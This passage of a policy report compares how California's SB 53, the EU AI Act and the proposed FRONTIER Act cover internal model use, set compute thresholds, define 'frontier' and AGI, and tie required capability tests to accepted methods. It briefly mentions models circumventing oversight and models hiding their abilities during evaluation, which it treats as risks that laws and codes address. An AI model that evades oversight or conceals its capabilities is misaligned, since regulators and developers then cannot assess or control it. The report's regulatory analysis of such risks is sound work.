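A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do, and some models may never leave the company. The House bill does not count giving a model to outside testers mainly for evaluation as deployment, and SB 53 has a similar exception. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so they could use a frontier model internally indefinitely without publishing one.

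Large developers still have duties for these models under both texts. SB 53 requires their frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must also review their risk assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The House bill similarly requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they review their assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. Both texts require developers to send periodic summaries of internal risks to officials rather than the public. Under the House bill, the outside assessors of the very largest developers would also have to examine internal use.

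For smaller frontier developers, the main protection is incident reporting. California's SB 53 counts stolen weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no such condition. If an intruder copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model and nobody was hurt, the federal bill would require the developer to report the theft within 72 hours, but SB 53 would not require a report of the theft itself.

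The EU Act regulates models placed on the market, which makes internal use harder to cover. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that screened European job applicants with an unreleased model would probably meet the second condition. If the developer releases the model, the lifecycle rule also covers its earlier internal use.

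A laboratory that uses an unreleased model only to design its next one is a harder case. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the laboratory could argue that it has no duties. The Commission could answer that the work is essential to the next product. The guidelines don't settle the question, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

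Legislators have started to consider this use directly. In November 2026, Representative Trahan was drafting changes to the FRONTIER Act that would make developers disclose any recursive self-improvement and have it audited. Recursive self-improvement here means using AI to build new models with few people involved. Lau and colleagues, who relay the news from Politico, also report that the new version would expand incident reporting. Without the full text, it isn't clear how much AI involvement would trigger these requirements or which developers they would cover.

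The July text already covers internal use, but its duties centre on catastrophic risk. A developer could conclude that a model writing training code poses no such risk and have little to disclose about it. If developers had to report the activity itself, officials would learn how much of the work AI was doing, regardless of how dangerous the developer thought it was. Drafters would still have to distinguish a model that designs and runs experiments from one that completes a programmer's lines of code, since most developers probably already use AI to complete code.

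According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November on technological developments, including the automation of AI research. The briefing did not propose new duties.

### How the thresholds can change

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the thresholds | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature, by a new law | Under Secretary, by regulation |
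| Review | When necessary | Yearly | At least every two years |
| Direction | Up or down | Up or down | Up only |
| Minimum delay | Usually three months for objections | Depends on the new law | 180 days after publication |

The Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold without a new law and can add benchmarks or other indicators of capability. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block these changes within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, confirms that the Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

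In California, the Department of Technology assesses the law's definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature. The definitions change only if the legislature acts.

The House bill would give the Under Secretary more power than California's department has, but only to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to publish each review's conclusion and the reasons for it, and would have to consider algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs and inflation when matching the thresholds to catastrophic risk.

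Some of these factors are reasons to raise a threshold. Inflation lowers the real value of the dollar thresholds, and better hardware lets more companies train harmless models with 10^26 operations. Algorithmic efficiency can be a reason to lower the compute threshold. At the threefold yearly gain used earlier, a dangerous ability would take about a ninth of today's compute by the first two-year review. The Under Secretary might then conclude that 10^26 no longer covered the models that present catastrophic risk, but only an act of Congress could lower it.

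The restriction protects developers, since no official could bring a company under the law by lowering a threshold. It also leaves any extension of the law to elected legislators. But under the criteria, the official is supposed to set an accurate threshold, and an official who can only raise it can't correct one that is too high.

### The review of the EU threshold

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's 10^25 threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

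That October, the Commission's research service published six studies. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach among their subjects. In February 2026, the Commission made the review a priority for the year but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis. This order is questionable because a higher compute threshold would leave more models below it, and the rules would cover those models only by designation, which depends on such criteria.

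In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi. The Omnibus, which took effect in July, changed many parts of the Act but not Article 51 or its threshold. The Act's scientific panel met in Brussels on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, but there is no public sign that the review has produced a decision. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in mid-December, the objection period would normally run until at least mid-March 2027.

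Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from the first version of our model, though the Commission could still designate it. The fallback for customers that don't know the original compute would rise too, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25, because the guidelines tie it to the legal threshold. The ordinary one-third test would not change.

### Adaptability and predictability

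A fixed threshold lets a developer plan a training run, budget for compliance and know which rules will apply, but it becomes less accurate each year. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that as a result, developers of harmless models pay for audits and reports while some risky models stay outside the law. She proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to consult industry, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

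CAISI is a reasonable choice because it already tests models and could revise a definition faster than Congress can pass a law. But Maldonado wants the definition to cover the models with dangerous capabilities while keeping the category relatively small. These aims will conflict if efficiency gains spread the same capabilities to hundreds of models. CAISI would then have to leave out some dangerous models or accept a large category, and Congress should make that choice before it delegates the definition.

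Changing the definition also creates a problem for developers in the middle of a training run. With 10,000 chips of the kind used in the earlier estimate, 10^26 operations take about 234 days. The House bill's notice period is 180 days, so if officials could lower the threshold, the law might come to cover a run that it didn't cover when the run began. A year's notice would give a developer time to finish a run of that length before the change took effect, and runs already under way could keep their old status until the developer released the model.

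Longer notice is better than allowing only increases, because it gives developers time to plan and still lets officials lower a threshold that has become too high. But it leaves newly dangerous models uncovered for up to a year. A regulator could reduce that risk by designating individual models in the meantime. The Commission has this power, but the House bill does not give it to the Under Secretary.

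## Whether the words "frontier" and "AGI" decide who is covered

People usually refer to these laws by the kind of AI they concern, such as "frontier", "advanced" or, more recently, "superintelligent" AI. But drafters can define these words however they like, so two laws about "frontier" AI can cover different models, and a law about "advanced" AI can cover the same models as one about "frontier" AI.

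### Four models under four texts

Suppose four companies each sell one model in California and the EU, and all four keep the weights to themselves.

- A large laboratory trained its newest model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model is among the best in the world at most tasks, including cyberattack. The laboratory earns $10 billion a year and has spent $25 billion on AI over three years.
- The startup from the earlier example, with $2 billion in AI spending and $10 million in revenue, trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Nobody has seriously tested the model's cyber abilities.
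- A company of 40 people distilled a model using 4 × 10^24 operations. The model is as good at cyberattack as the laboratory's and mediocre at everything else.
- A software company trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and free models now beat it on every test. The company earns $1 billion a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years.

The table treats the July text of the FRONTIER Act as if Congress had passed it.

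| Model | SB 53 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk class) | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, 3 × 10^26 | Frontier model, heavier duties | Presumed covered | Unclear, probably covered | Frontier model, heaviest duties |
| Startup, 2 × 10^26 | Frontier model, lighter duties | Presumed covered | Unclear | Frontier model, lighter duties |
| Distilled, 4 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model | Unclear: covered only if the Commission designates it | Unclear, probably covered | Not a frontier model |
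| Outdated, 1.2 × 10^26 | Frontier model, heavier duties | Unclear: presumed covered, but the provider can contest it | Unclear, probably not covered | Frontier model, heavier duties |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply the word "frontier" to the laboratory's model, the startup's model and the outdated model. The executive order's term "covered frontier model" probably includes the laboratory's model and the distilled one, so only the laboratory's model is likely to be "frontier" under all three texts. The EU Act's coverage clause doesn't use the word, but it presumes that the three models SB 53 labels "frontier" belong in its stricter class.

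The results don't match the level of danger very well either. The distilled model could do as much damage in a cyberattack as the laboratory's, but neither American statute would cover it. The outdated model is probably the least dangerous of the four, yet its developer has more duties than the startup.

The executive-order column is uncertain throughout because the threshold is classified. The Federal Register text sets no compute or revenue condition, so a high enough cyber score should be enough to cover the distilled model. But the August framework reportedly requires "state-of-the-art capabilities", and it isn't clear whether a model that excels at one thing has them. The EU Act also doesn't specify whether one outstanding ability is enough to match the most advanced models.

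Laws with nearly identical definitions can still cover different models. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that the two laws define a frontier model in the same way, except that New York's also requires a connection to the state. A model trained in California and kept out of New York would therefore count as a frontier model only under California's law.

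The FRONTIER Act could also restrict a model that it doesn't define as "frontier". If the Secretary of Commerce suspended the laboratory's model by emergency order, the order would normally extend to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A distilled model could qualify with a twenty-fifth of the threshold compute. The order would bind the laboratory, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It probably wouldn't bind an independent company that had only collected the outputs from the internet.

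### The same threshold under another name

A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, uses the term "advanced artificial intelligence system". According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill defines this as a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would therefore cover the same three models as SB 53.

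The Senate bill would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that did not comply could not deploy a model or release it as open source, and would be fined at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update mentions no revenue condition. SB 53 requires the startup to publish a short report about its model, whereas the Senate bill could keep the same model off the market.

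Even the FRONTIER Act's sponsors use "frontier" and "advanced" interchangeably. Both words appear in the title of their press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The two words don't refer to separate levels of regulation, since the bill defines no category of "advanced" AI.

Maldonado describes "frontier models" as a term meant for a small group of highly capable general-purpose models that could pose unusually serious risks. This fairly describes what legislators want to regulate. Maldonado's description fits the laboratory's model well and the outdated one poorly, but the legal definition treats them alike.

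### Three definitions of AGI

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. More exact definitions differ in what they measure.

| Source | Definition | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Performance across the economy |
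| ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks | A system that can efficiently learn new skills outside its training data | How quickly it masters unfamiliar tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, in its 2026 expert survey | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Comparison with strong professionals in each occupation |

A system could meet one definition of AGI and fail the others. If it did most paid work better than people but needed millions of examples to learn anything new, it would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by ARC Prize's. The reverse would be true of a system that mastered any unfamiliar puzzle within minutes but couldn't finish a week's office work. A system that surpassed the best professionals in every desk job except one would still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

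"Superintelligence" usually means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly everything, so the term has the same difficulty at a higher level. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses it only for government planning. If testing suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the Department of Energy would have to propose options for oversight, possibly including nationalisation. A loose definition does less harm there because the immediate result is a set of proposals to Congress rather than a fine for a company.

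### The argument over Astra

The disagreement over AGI became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of how well a system handles unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize had published two very different scores, one for each harness it used. The Spanish-language business outlet Expansión ran a headline meaning "AGI has arrived".

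ARC Prize stated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised such claims, disputed that Astra qualified. ARC Prize treats its benchmark, which has "AGI" in its name, as evidence about one part of general intelligence. A score on unfamiliar environments would be weak evidence of AGI under OpenAI's Charter, because the Charter's definition concerns paid work.

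Suppose a law had required developers to notify the government before releasing "an AGI", with a fine of $1 million a day for failing to do so. OpenAI could have argued that the organisation behind the benchmark did not call Astra AGI, while an official could have cited the headline score and a different definition. Both arguments would have been reasonable, and a court would have had to settle a scientific dispute before deciding whether the company had missed a filing deadline.

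American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty if the law is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids. If the law doesn't define AGI, a company that wants investors to believe it has built AGI can also assure regulators that it hasn't.

OpenAI's commercial agreement with Microsoft had a similar problem, because it gave the two companies different rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Large sums depended on the term, and in December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had tied it to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

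Legislators could do the same by defining AGI as, for example, a model that passes a specified test. That definition would be usable, but the test would decide who was covered, whatever word the law used. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Executive Order 14409 uses the term "AGI".

### How courts use labels

The best argument that labels matter is that legal texts are rarely complete. When a text does define a term, courts usually follow the definition, even an odd one. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered a law that defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It held that the law's protection against retaliation did not cover an employee who had reported misconduct only inside his company, although most people would call him a whistleblower.

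In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court gave the label more weight. Prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical-weapons law after she put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and letterbox. The law's definition covered almost any chemical that could cause harm. The majority read it more narrowly, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. Justice Scalia objected that the definition clearly covered what she did. The majority was also worried about federal law taking over ordinary crimes that states usually handle, so the case doesn't establish that a label generally overrides a definition.

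These cases would not help the owner of the outdated model. The definition sets the threshold at "greater than" 10^26 operations, and 1.2 × 10^26 is greater, so a court would have nothing to interpret. The cases could help a small firm that downloads someone else's frontier model and briefly fine-tunes it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves this firm's status unclear. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan doesn't settle the question, because it counts "any subsequent substantial modification" without specifying whose. A judge could reasonably add that nobody would ordinarily use "frontier developer" for a firm that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning.

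Better drafting can make such arguments unnecessary. The House bill uses the awkward phrase "initiated the training of", while California's definition, as Gluck shows, refers to the amount of compute the developer intends to use. A California court therefore wouldn't need to work out what "frontier" implies about an unfinished training run.

### Limits on agencies

Labels can also limit the rules an agency makes. Gluck notes that New York's regulators have rulemaking power. If they required frontier developers to assess discrimination in hiring, developers could object that the statute concerns frontier models and catastrophic risk. Maldonado makes a similar argument about policy, warning against turning the frontier category into a catch-all when other laws already deal with discrimination and surveillance.

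New York's statutory definitions would support most of that objection. The words themselves matter more under the executive order, which keeps its threshold secret. "Frontier" and "advanced cyber capabilities" are the main public limits on what the director of the National Security Agency can designate. If the director designated the outdated model, its developer could argue to Congress or the press, though not in court, that the model was neither at the frontier nor advanced.

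The order also uses "frontier models", without "covered" and without a definition, in the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. The omission does no harm, because that clause applies to all "new AI models, including frontier models", whichever models count as frontier.

### Federal preemption

The word "frontier" could matter most in practice for state law. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would block new state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The heading for each of these subjects begins with "Frontier AI", but the text below it refers to "an AI model", and the section defines a developer to include anyone who builds or owns one.

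The difference probably matters little for transparency and auditing, because those paragraphs concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. The paragraph on incident reporting is broader and includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model".

Suppose a state required every AI developer to report stolen weights, and a thief copied the distilled model. Read literally, section 9 would stop the state from enforcing its law against the small company. The federal reporting duty wouldn't apply either, since the distilled model is not a frontier model. The company would then have no enforceable duty to report the theft, even though the model was excellent at cyberattack. But if the heading limits the paragraph to frontier models, the state could still enforce its law.

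Courts don't let a heading override clear text, but they may use it to interpret unclear text. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court decided that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law against destroying evidence, and the leading opinion relied partly on a heading that referred to records. The state could also point out that the House bill defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model, which suggests its drafters were thinking of frontier models when they wrote the paragraph. The narrower reading seems better, but the state shouldn't have to win a lawsuit to establish it.

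Saxena reports that Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. That description fits both readings. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in place, so the theft-reporting law should remain in force under either reading.

Another part of the original package, the Great American AI Act, would apply far beyond frontier models. Saxena describes a three-year preemption of state laws on how developers build AI, which Trahan's office said would include a California law requiring summaries of training data. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would affect training disclosure rules only where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A legislator told only that both proposals preempt state AI laws could easily misjudge how many laws each would preempt.

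### Agreements without penalties

Labels matter more in political agreements, where no court is likely to interpret a definition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

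The commitments apply only to the companies that signed the accord, however superintelligence is defined. A seventh company with an equally capable model has promised nothing. But the accord's title affects what people expect from the signatories. A company that failed to appoint an auditor might argue that it had not built a superintelligence, and critics could answer that it had signed an accord about preparing for one. Because the accord has no penalties, this kind of public pressure is one of the few ways to hold a company to its promise.

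The accord's title could also narrow its focus over time. Officials overseeing the accord who think of superintelligence as a single system that surpasses people at everything might pay little attention to the distilled model, which does only one dangerous thing well.

### Cross-references in the FRONTIER Act

The text of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's website, dated 22 July, has a drafting error in the provisions that determine who is covered. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to several of them by letter. For example, the definition of a frontier developer cites the compute specification in "subsection (l)", which doesn't exist in that section.

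| Letter used in references | Numbered definition | Term |
|---|---|---|
| k | 11 | Frontier developer |
| l | 12 | Frontier model |
| o | 15 | Large frontier developer |
| p | 16 | Material modification |
| t | 20 | Substantial modification |
| v | 22 | Very large frontier developer |

Each letter's position in the alphabet matches a definition's number, so the references are presumably left over from a draft with lettered definitions. A court would almost certainly read "l" as definition 12. The mistake is still worth correcting, because the Under Secretary's power to raise the thresholds relies on the same references. The official version introduced the next day, which LegiScan links to, is the better source for quoting a definition by number or letter, because the drafters may have fixed the references there.

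## How a law can tie a required test to an accepted method

Suppose a developer has a legal duty to find out whether its model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer asks the model twenty multiple-choice questions, records a low score and releases the model. Whether this test satisfies the duty depends on how the law ties the duty to an accepted testing method.

Legislators have at least seven ways to make the connection. The table starts with the one that leaves developers the most freedom.

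| Technique | Example or typical wording | Who chooses the method | Who may depart from it | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53: describe how the developer "approaches" using outside standards | Developer | Developer, by changing its framework | State proves that the developer broke its framework or misled the public |
| Quality term | EU Act: protocols "reflecting the state of the art" | Developer, subject to the Commission's judgement | Any provider, if its own method is as good | Provider shows that its method is adequate |
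| Code of practice | EU Act: providers "may rely on codes of practice" | Code's drafters set criteria; provider picks tests | Any provider | Provider, but with a recognised way of showing compliance |
| Harmonised standard | EU Act: "presumption of conformity" | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Any provider, which then loses the presumption | Authority disproves conformity |
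| Agency rule | FRONTIER Act: regulations setting "minimum requirements" | Under Secretary of Commerce | Nobody, unless the rule allows it | Government proves a breach |
| Fixed edition | "In accordance with Standard X, 2026 edition" | Standards body writes it; legislature or agency selects it | Nobody without a waiver | Government proves a breach |
| Named institution | "As determined by the National Institute" | The institution | Nobody | Developer overturns the result, if it can appeal |

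### Disclosure in California

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer's framework only to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including outside standards and its own capability thresholds. A framework explaining why the developer rejected every outside standard might well satisfy the text. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm summary in National Law Review, says the framework must describe how the developer "incorporates" standards, which makes the duty sound a little stronger than it is.

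The law binds a developer to "implement" and "comply with" whatever it publishes, which favours vague frameworks. A company that promises fifty attempts at each test task and makes thirty has broken the law, but one that promises "appropriate testing" and makes one attempt probably hasn't. The Attorney General enforces these duties and would have to prove the breach, because the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

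A developer can also replace its method, but it has to publish a materially changed framework with a justification within 30 days. A weaker test could therefore be in use for a month before outsiders learned of it. The developer with the twenty questions complies in California if its framework describes a test of that kind and it doesn't mislead anyone about the result. The main benefit of California's approach is that people can compare frameworks and criticise the weak ones.

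### "State of the art" in the EU Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. The article doesn't specify a protocol, so providers choose their own, but the Commission can find that choice inadequate. Because the protocols must reflect the state of the art, the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve. For example, a set of twenty multiple-choice questions might have passed as a serious biology test in 2022 but would almost certainly fail now.

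The two halves of the phrase can conflict, because a protocol usually becomes standardised after specialists have used it for some time, and by then a newer one may be better. There is no official European standard for testing general-purpose models, so "standardised" presumably means that the provider has written the protocol down and applies it the same way each time.

Article 55 gives providers two easier ways to show that they comply. They may rely on a code of practice until the standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. After that, providers that comply with the standard are presumed to meet the duties it covers. Providers that use neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

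### What the Code of Practice asks of a test

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. It commits signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

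Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art. The chapter lists suitable methods, including question sets, practical tasks, attempts to defeat safeguards, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. It doesn't prescribe any one of these for every model. Instead it sets criteria that a signatory's tests have to meet:

- **Validity.** The result should be sound within the test and should also hold in the conditions where people will use the model.
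- **Reproducibility.** Another team with the same materials should be able to get the same result.
- **Elicitation.** Testers should try as hard to bring out an ability as a realistic attacker would, and should guard against a model that hides what it can do.
- **Open-ended testing.** Some of the work should look for abilities that nobody predicted.

Providers run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. They then send the AI Office a report on the model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. The chapter also calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

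The developer with the twenty questions would fail on several counts. A multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether someone could carry out the laboratory work, and one pass through a short list is a weak attempt to bring out an ability. But the Code doesn't specify how many volunteers an uplift study needs or how large an effect should cause concern. Two signatories could run quite different biology tests and both make a fair case that they had complied.

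Other parts of the Code need interpretation too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It appeared fifteen months after the Code and includes a checklist for the measure it treats as most in need of clarification. That measure only concerns how to divide up jobs, which is easier than deciding whether a test is state of the art.

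### Who signed, and what signing does

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Meta's refusal doesn't exempt it from Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* explains that the Code isn't legally binding, but a provider that stays outside it has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures ensure compliance. The Commission mostly has to check whether a signatory did what the Code says, whereas it first has to decide whether a non-signatory's method is adequate. Soares reports that the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety in July 2026, so reviewing many methods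 that companies devised themselves would be a real burden. The Act also lets the Commission take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The law firm overstates the endorsement's effect, though, when it writes that the Code has "general validity" through it. Under Recital 117, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* page, the Commission may confer general validity by an implementing act, which is a formal legal instrument. The Commission's endorsement in August 2025 was an opinion that the Code was adequate. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, which has since changed the relevant paragraph of Article 56, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its conclusion. The new paragraph contains no power to approve a code for the whole Union, and although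 the recital still mentions that power, a recital can't create it.

Following the Code therefore helps a provider argue that it has complied with the law, but does not establish that it has. If the Commission thought a signatory's biology test inadequate even though the signatory had followed every measure, the signatory would have a strong argument but no presumption in its favour.

### Harmonised standards

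A harmonised standard would give the provider a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. If a harmonised standard contained a biology test and a provider ran it correctly, the Commission could no longer simply ask the provider to justify its method, but would have to show what was wrong with it.

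A standard gets this status in several steps:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies, listing the legal duties it wants the standard to cover.
2. A committee of experts drafts the standard.
3. The standards bodies hold a public enquiry, revise the draft and adopt it.
4. The Commission checks the text against the Act.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

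For general-purpose models, the process has not reached its first step, the Commission's request for standards. A standard cannot be cited without a request, according to *From policy to practice navigating the path to OJEU citation* (2026), training material from CEN and CENELEC, the two private bodies that write most European standards. The current request covers ten areas, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and the FAQ describes all of this work as for high-risk AI systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards work on general-purpose models because it wants to test the Code first. The Omnibus added a new duty for the Commission to request standards, but that duty, too, concerns high-risk systems.

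Work on the standards for high-risk systems shows how long a model standard might take. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. By October 2025 the work was so far behind that CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), but adoption alone doesn't create the presumption of conformity. The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that late standards had made compliance more burdensome, and it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

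If the standards bodies refuse a request or take too long, the Commission can write its own technical rules, which Article 41 of the Act calls common specifications. Following them also creates a presumption of conformity, including for general-purpose models, according to the copy of the Act on SpringLex (2024). The FAQ's statement that the presumption is "unique to harmonised standards" is therefore correct only as a comparison with codes of practice.

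The Commission is probably right to wait. A presumption of conformity protects a provider that runs the approved test even if the test is bad, and to challenge that provider, officials would have to argue against a method they had endorsed. But Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and providers that want certainty about their evaluations have no standard to follow.

### Minimum requirements set by an agency

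Section 3 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would more directly require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to issue these regulations within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. They would have to cover every element the bill requires in a framework, including how a developer assesses whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk.

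The bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe a test method by regulation. A regulation could require an uplift study with at least forty volunteers, and a developer that used its own twenty questions instead would break the law. The bill doesn't give developers a right to use an equivalent method, though the regulation could include one. The Under Secretary could also require very little. A regulation that only required developers to "describe their evaluation methods" would still address the element, and the result would be much like California's law.

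The bill applies the usual federal procedure for rules, so the Under Secretary would have to publish a draft, take public comments and respond to the important ones. 180 days would be quick even for an uncontroversial regulation. Frameworks would be due a year after enactment at the earliest, so if the rule were six months late, developers would have to write them without knowing the minimum requirements.

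A separate provision covers the government's own tests. Before making the finding that supports a final emergency order against a model, the Secretary of Commerce must apply any relevant methods the department has published and attach the resulting technical assessment. If the department has published no relevant methods, this requirement does not apply. The provision is meant to make emergency decisions more disciplined, but it also gives the department a reason not to publish such methods.

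### What "widely-accepted" would require

The House bill also refers to existing methods. A large developer's framework must include information on how the developer incorporates into it "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", along with best practices, frameworks and methods "for risk mitigation". This wording is somewhat stronger than California's because it implies that the developer does incorporate them.

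The phrase may not cover tests at all. The bill defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, which treats assessment and mitigation as separate activities. The words "for risk mitigation" at the end of the clause could limit the phrase to mitigation. The provision on assessing a model's capabilities comes two items later and mentions no outside methods. A developer could argue that it must use widely accepted safeguards but can test however it likes, subject to the Under Secretary's regulations.

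If the phrase does cover tests, a developer still has to find some that are widely accepted. For a dangerous capability with no agreed test, there are three plausible readings:

- The developer has nothing to incorporate, and can say so.
- The method that most large developers use counts as widely accepted, even if nobody outside those companies has endorsed it.
- The developer has to use the nearest general framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers testing only in broad terms.

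On the second reading, a handful of companies would set the legal standard by using similar tests. If four of five companies used twenty multiple-choice questions, the fifth could cite their practice to justify doing the same. A company with a better test would not have to use it, because few companies use a new method at first.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described this problem in 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. If a law refers to generally accepted technical rules, officials only need to find out what most practitioners do, but the law will lag behind new techniques. If it refers to the state of the art, general acceptance no longer settles the question, and officials have to work through the experts' disagreements themselves. Roughly speaking, the House bill uses the general acceptance standard and the EU Act uses the state of the art. General acceptance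 suits a mature field, but I expect it would require very little in AI testing, where practice is young and methods change quickly.

The bill also requires a large developer's yearly audit to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches". Auditors do have agreed ways to sample records and check internal controls. They could use these to confirm that a company ran the twenty questions its framework promised, but the audit would not cover whether the questions measured anything.

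### A fixed edition or a named institution

A law can also name one edition of a standard and require developers to follow it. Americans call this incorporation by reference. That edition becomes part of the law, and a later one has no legal effect until the legislature or agency adopts it. This provides certainty, because a court could establish whether a developer ran the required test without judging whether the test was any good. But a developer that knows of a better method still has to run the required one, unless the law provides for waivers. None of the main AI laws ties a capability test to a fixed edition.

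A law can instead require a result from a named institution and let that institution choose the method. This gives up some certainty for flexibility, because the institution can change its test quickly. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 comes close to this, although developers take part voluntarily. The testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be compulsory. A developer doesn't have to defend a method of its own, but to challenge a result it has to persuade the institution or a court that the result was wrong, which is very difficult if it can't see the test.

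### Small aircraft under Part 23

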